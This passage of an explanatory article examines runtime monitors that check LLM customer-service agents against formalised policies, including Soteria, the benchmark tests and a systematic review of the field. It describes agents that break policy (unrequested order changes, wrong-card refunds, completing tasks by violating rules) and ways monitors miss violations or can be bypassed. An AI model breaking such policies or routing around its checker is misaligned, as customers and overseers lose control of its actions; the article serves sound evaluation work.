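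| The refund for a returned item goes to the original payment method or a gift card | Any payment method in the customer's profile is acceptable | Refunding a different credit card |
| The agent describes a change to an order and gets the customer's explicit agreement first | None | Changing the order without asking |

The refund tool might itself reject the wrong card, but a buyer would need to check that. The third rule has no formula because the customer agrees in conversation, and the formulas cover only tool calls.

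Some formulas are stricter than the policy seems to require. Canceling a trip violates the flown-flight rule if the agent never called the tool that checks whether the customer has flown, even if it correctly worked out from the reservation dates that they hadn't. Another formula requires the same check before an agent that has looked up a reservation transfers the customer to a human, even when the customer is only asking about baggage. The unguarded agent may therefore have followed the policy in more than 64% of tasks.

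In another disputed case, an agent upgraded a customer to business class and then canceled the reservation. He and colleagues call this a violation, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit. The benchmark's original policy lets any customer change cabin and lets business passengers cancel at any time, so it isn't obvious that doing one after the other breaks a rule, and only the airline could say whether it meant to allow this.

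The shared formulas affect conformance much more than completion, which the benchmark judged independently. GPT-5.4-mini completed 30 of the 50 tasks with Soteria, compared with 24 without it. In those 30 tasks, the final database matched the outcome the benchmark's designers considered correct. In the other 20, the formulas are the only evidence that the agent broke no rule. The agent may have failed some of those tasks because it made a forbidden change that no formula covers.

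The tasks that tested the system also helped to shape its rules, because He and colleagues revised their formulas while auditing the results. An independent test would separate the two:

1. The developers finalize the formulas before anyone writes the test tasks. Some tasks should involve customers who press for something the policy forbids.
2. People who know the policy but haven't seen the formulas read the conversations and traces, including those of unfinished tasks, and mark every violation.
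3. The testers compare these judgments with the monitor's. They report how many violations the monitor missed and how many permitted calls it blocked.
4. They also insert known violations, such as a $300 payment for a delay, to see whether the monitor blocks them.

Dantas and colleagues point out that proving a formula correct would require another formal description of the policy, which someone would have to prove correct in turn. Human reviewers avoid this problem because they judge individual cases, though they will sometimes disagree about what the policy means.

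Such a test also needs many runs. If the true violation rate were 5.8% and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no violation in 50 runs would be 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5%. So 50 clean runs can't rule out a rate of nearly 6% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 clean runs.

### A systematic review of the evidence

Dantas and colleagues' survey is a systematic review, meaning they fixed their search terms and selection criteria in advance. In May 2026 they searched six databases for work published since 2022 on specifying, verifying or enforcing rules for language-model agents. They found 71 distinct records and rejected 24 after reading the titles and abstracts and another 9 after reading the full texts, leaving 38 studies.

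They conclude that no approach in these studies combines five desirable properties:

| Property | Meaning | An approach that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every plan that the checker approves satisfies the rule | A language model that judges plans |
| Completeness | The check covers the whole plan | A monitor that looks only at the next action |
| Scalability | The method works for long, open-ended tasks | A model checker that examines every possible state |
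| Semantic grounding | The formulas mean what the policy's authors intended | A verifier that relies on an unchecked translation |
| Utility preservation | The agent can still do its job | A monitor that blocks a call and offers no alternative |

The verified systems handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. Dantas and colleagues estimate that long tasks, such as software engineering, take 50 to more than 500 actions.

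They also graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medical research for how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. In their version, a claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of four problems: weak methods, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at "very low", the bottom of the scale, and none stayed at "high". These are six of the nine:

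| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 test cases | Moderate |
| Models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time | At least four studies | Moderate |
| Runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in limited domains | Two studies | Very low |
| Checks of workflow graphs find structural defects in under a second | One study of 18 workflows | Very low |
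| A monitor can warn of a violation up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study in two domains | Very low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success | One study | Very low |

The two "moderate" claims aren't evidence that a constraint works. The first is about how unsafe agents are, and the second is about well-formed formulas, which can still have the wrong meaning. More studies could raise the grade for the claim of 100% conformance, but that claim would still give false assurance if each team again scored its agents with the same formulas its monitor enforced.

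The review has weaknesses of its own. One person did the main screening and didn't keep the individual records. In September 2026, three of the authors independently screened 37 records from a repeat of the search. They mostly agreed (kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But they found ten relevant papers that the review had missed, and judged that three of its 38 studies didn't meet its criteria.

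There is also more evidence on whether enforcement reduces safe success than the table suggests. Dantas and colleagues write that Kamath and colleagues, who developed Agent-C, did not report safe success. But Kamath and colleagues' completion figures are in effect safe success rates, and Agent-C raised them on the same family of tasks.

Soteria, which is not among the 38 studies, checks whole plans and had a higher safe success rate than any other monitor in the main test. It still doesn't have all five properties, because its plans were short and people had to correct its formulas. He and colleagues have published their code, so another team could repeat the test.

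A less systematic search by Dantas and colleagues, which ran to the end of August 2026, found two more relevant benchmarks. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint. On the other, an agent designed for safety had a much smaller gap between safety and completion than ordinary agents did.

### Questions to ask about a claim

The first five questions below concern whether the constraint is real, and a good test score can't make up for a bad answer to any of them. The other four concern how well the constraint works.

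1. **Must the agent follow the plan that passed the check?** If not, the proof may describe a plan that the agent abandons.
2. **Which parts of the policy have no formula, and who compared the two?** This exposes rules that nobody enforces, such as getting the customer's agreement.
3. **Who counted the violations, and against what?** If the developers used the monitor's own formulas, their conformance figure can't reveal a mistake in those formulas.
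4. **Does every action go through the checker, and do the tools work as described?** An agent may have another way to act, or the proof may rest on a false description of a tool.
5. **What happens if a check fails or the plan changes?** Some systems continue anyway, as Soteria does when it runs out of retries, and then everything depends on the monitor.
6. **How many tasks did the agent complete without a violation, and what happened in the rest?** The four counts reveal an agent that obeys the rules by giving up, or one that completes tasks by breaking them.
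7. **How did the same agent do without the constraint, and with a simpler one?** The improvement may come from the model or from one part of the system. He and colleagues, for example, never tested Soteria's monitor without a plan.
8. **How closely did the test resemble the intended use?** An agent that conforms in short tasks with honest customers may fail in longer ones, or when someone presses it to break a rule.
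9. **How many runs were there, and has another team repeated them?** A small test can miss a rare violation, and a single team may not notice its own mistakes.
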